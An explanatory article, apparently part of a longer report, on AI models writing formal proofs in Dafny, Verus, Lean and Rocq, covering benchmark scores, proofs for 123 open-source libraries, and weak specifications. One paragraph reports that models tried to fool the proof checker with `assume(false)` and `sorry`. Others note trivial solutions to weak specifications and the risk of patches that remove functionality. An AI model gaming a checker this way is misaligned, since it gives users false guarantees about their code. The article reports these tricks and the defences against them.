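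Dafny's tasks are also easier to prove in one respect. Its whole numbers can't overflow, whereas Verus uses Rust's ordinary numbers, so the model has to prove that no calculation overflows. A low score in Verus can therefore reflect a stronger guarantee. Bursuc and colleagues add that Verus is newer and has less public code, and that models learned Lean mostly from mathematics. They also suspect their set-up put Lean at a disadvantage, because a person writing a Lean proof constantly sees what remains to be proved, while the models saw this only after each attempt.

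A language model translated most of the specifications into at least one of the three languages, and some changed meaning in translation. Bursuc and colleagues inspected up to five successful solutions for each combination of language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poorly translated, so in roughly a quarter of these successes the model had proved something other than what the task's author intended. In the Dafny sample, the only such problem they found was that models gave trivial solutions where the specifications were weak.

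The models also tried to bypass the checker. In Verus, `assume(false)` adds an impossible assumption, after which the checker accepts everything. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues searched the solutions for these tricks and kept the models from editing the specifications, and a team that relies on proofs needs to do the same.

### Higher scores, and programs that are correct but too slow

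Scores have risen quickly since then. In Lean, *WybeCoder* (2026) raised the share of Verina tasks solved on a small budget from 15% to 55%, which includes disproofs. By October 2026, agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 Lean tasks in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026). Claude Opus 5 solved 99 at low effort, but 87 under a stricter rule about axioms, which are statements that the checker accepts without proof. The other 12 solutions relied on axioms that a cautious user might not accept.

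Comparing these scores with the 27% for Lean is risky because the tasks differ. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) used only 423 of the original benchmark's Lean tasks, leaving out six of the nine sources because of their specifications.

*Vero* (2026) sets agents the harder task of building whole verified repositories and gives credit only if they prove every specification. A partial score could come from the easy parts alone, and an unproved specification might mean that the code is wrong.

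Even a complete proof covers only what the specification mentions. In *AxDafny* (2026), an agent tried to write verified Dafny programs for 100 medium-difficulty contest problems and succeeded on 52. The researchers then translated these 52 programs into Python and ran the contest's own tests. Six passed, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. None failed because of a wrong answer, but a specification like the one for `Largest` does not limit running time. Some of the 44 might have been fast enough in a faster language than Python.

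### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

All these benchmarks involve new programs. In a project with the verification company Theorem, Claude instead wrote proofs for existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

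The specifications came from fuzz harnesses. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes, and a fuzz harness is the short program that passes these inputs to a library. Many projects already had harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned them into proofs:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that make the program crash if it uses memory incorrectly.
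2. Software generates a theorem which says, in essence, that this program never crashes. It includes a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux.
3. Claude writes a proof, and the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new theorem for the patched program.

The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Fuzzing can test only a tiny fraction of these, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes. The theorem also requires the program to end normally on each input, with no memory errors or failed checks, so Claude also had to prove that the loops end, in code that did not follow rules like Holzmann's.

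The project covered 239 harnesses and uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions one of the bugs, a security flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. When a library had such a bug, the theorem applies to the patched version, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee.

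The new proofs are usually compared with the proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel that took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. At that rate, proofs for 123 libraries would have been impractical. But the seL4 proof shows that the kernel's behaviour matches a full description of what it should do, while most of the new theorems only rule out crashes. Some harnesses check more, such as whether decompressing a compressed file restores the original. Even that check is weak, because a compressor that leaves every file unchanged would pass it.

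Claude also produced two proofs of a stronger kind, according to OpenNET. One shows that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its format. The other, written with Verus, shows that a new Rust interpreter for a subset of Python matches a formal description of how CPython behaves. The description could be wrong, so the project also compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

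The theorems apply only to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. Many servers run several threads at once, and faults can then depend on which thread reaches the shared data first. Each program also had to contain all its libraries in one file. These limits are not fundamental. By September 2026, other researchers had published a proof for xv6, a small teaching operating system, that covers eight processor cores running together. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers.

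### What people still have to read and trust

The proofs for the 123 libraries are too long to review. They total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which would take 900,000 hours to read once at 200 lines an hour. Nobody needs to read them, because Rocq checks every step, so a mistake by Claude leads to a rejected proof instead of a false guarantee.

People have to trust Rocq and the compiler, operating system and hardware it relies on. They also have to trust that the mathematical model matches real processors and Linux. They don't have to trust the compiler that produced the verified program, because the theorem is about the program's machine code. But the verified program is a RISC-V test program with extra checks. Someone who uses the same library on a phone runs different machine code and still has to trust the compiler that produced it.

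The patches also need checking, because removing a program's functionality is an easy way to prove that it never crashes. The project therefore penalised patches, rewarded Claude for proving which inputs a patch affects, and kept a log for auditing. A maintainer still has to decide whether each patch is the right fix.

That leaves the theorem. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified". For these libraries, the answer is in the harness, and Lim and colleagues argue that most fuzz harnesses make poor specifications. They illustrate this with an invented library that reads data in pieces. In simplified form, its reading function is:

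```c
if (pos >= size) return 0;
if (len > size) len = size;    // should be: size - pos
memcpy(buf, data + pos, len);
pos = pos + len;
```

`pos` is the current position in the data, and `len` is the number of bytes to read. Suppose the data has 64 bytes and a program reads 40 of them, then another 40. The second read starts at byte 40 and ends at byte 80, which is 16 bytes too far. A typical fuzz harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. The first read always starts at zero, where the faulty limit is correct, so the theorem about the harness is true and Claude could prove it. The library would then count as verified, even though a program that reads twice could leak the contents of memory past the end of the data.

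Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. On average, the fuzz harnesses called only 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. The figure was 58.0% for zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, a library for the JSON data format. These percentages don't count functions that the library calls internally, so the proofs may cover more code than the percentages suggest. But a harness that calls every function can still try only one order of calls.

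They propose *verification harnesses*, which treat the input as a list of instructions such as open, read, read and close. The harness skips instructions that would break the library's rules, for example reading from something that is not open. A proof should then cover every program that uses the library correctly. Agents wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries, and the average share of functions called rose to 89.3%. Running the harnesses as ordinary fuzz tests has already revealed new bugs. Nobody has proved the new theorems yet, and doing so will be harder because the proofs must cover sequences of calls of any length.

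These harnesses can have gaps too. The one that Lim and colleagues print for their example library requests between 0 and 63 bytes at a time, although the rules they list allow 64, the full size of its buffer. It also never has two sets of data open at once, a legal use that they say a fuzz harness misses. A proof about this harness would therefore not cover every correct program, contrary to the harness's description. The harness is about 50 lines long, so a reader can find these gaps in a few minutes.

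That becomes harder as libraries grow. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt internet traffic, because each offers more than 2,000 functions. A harness for that many functions would be too large for people to review properly, and the researchers did not want to rely on an unreviewed specification.
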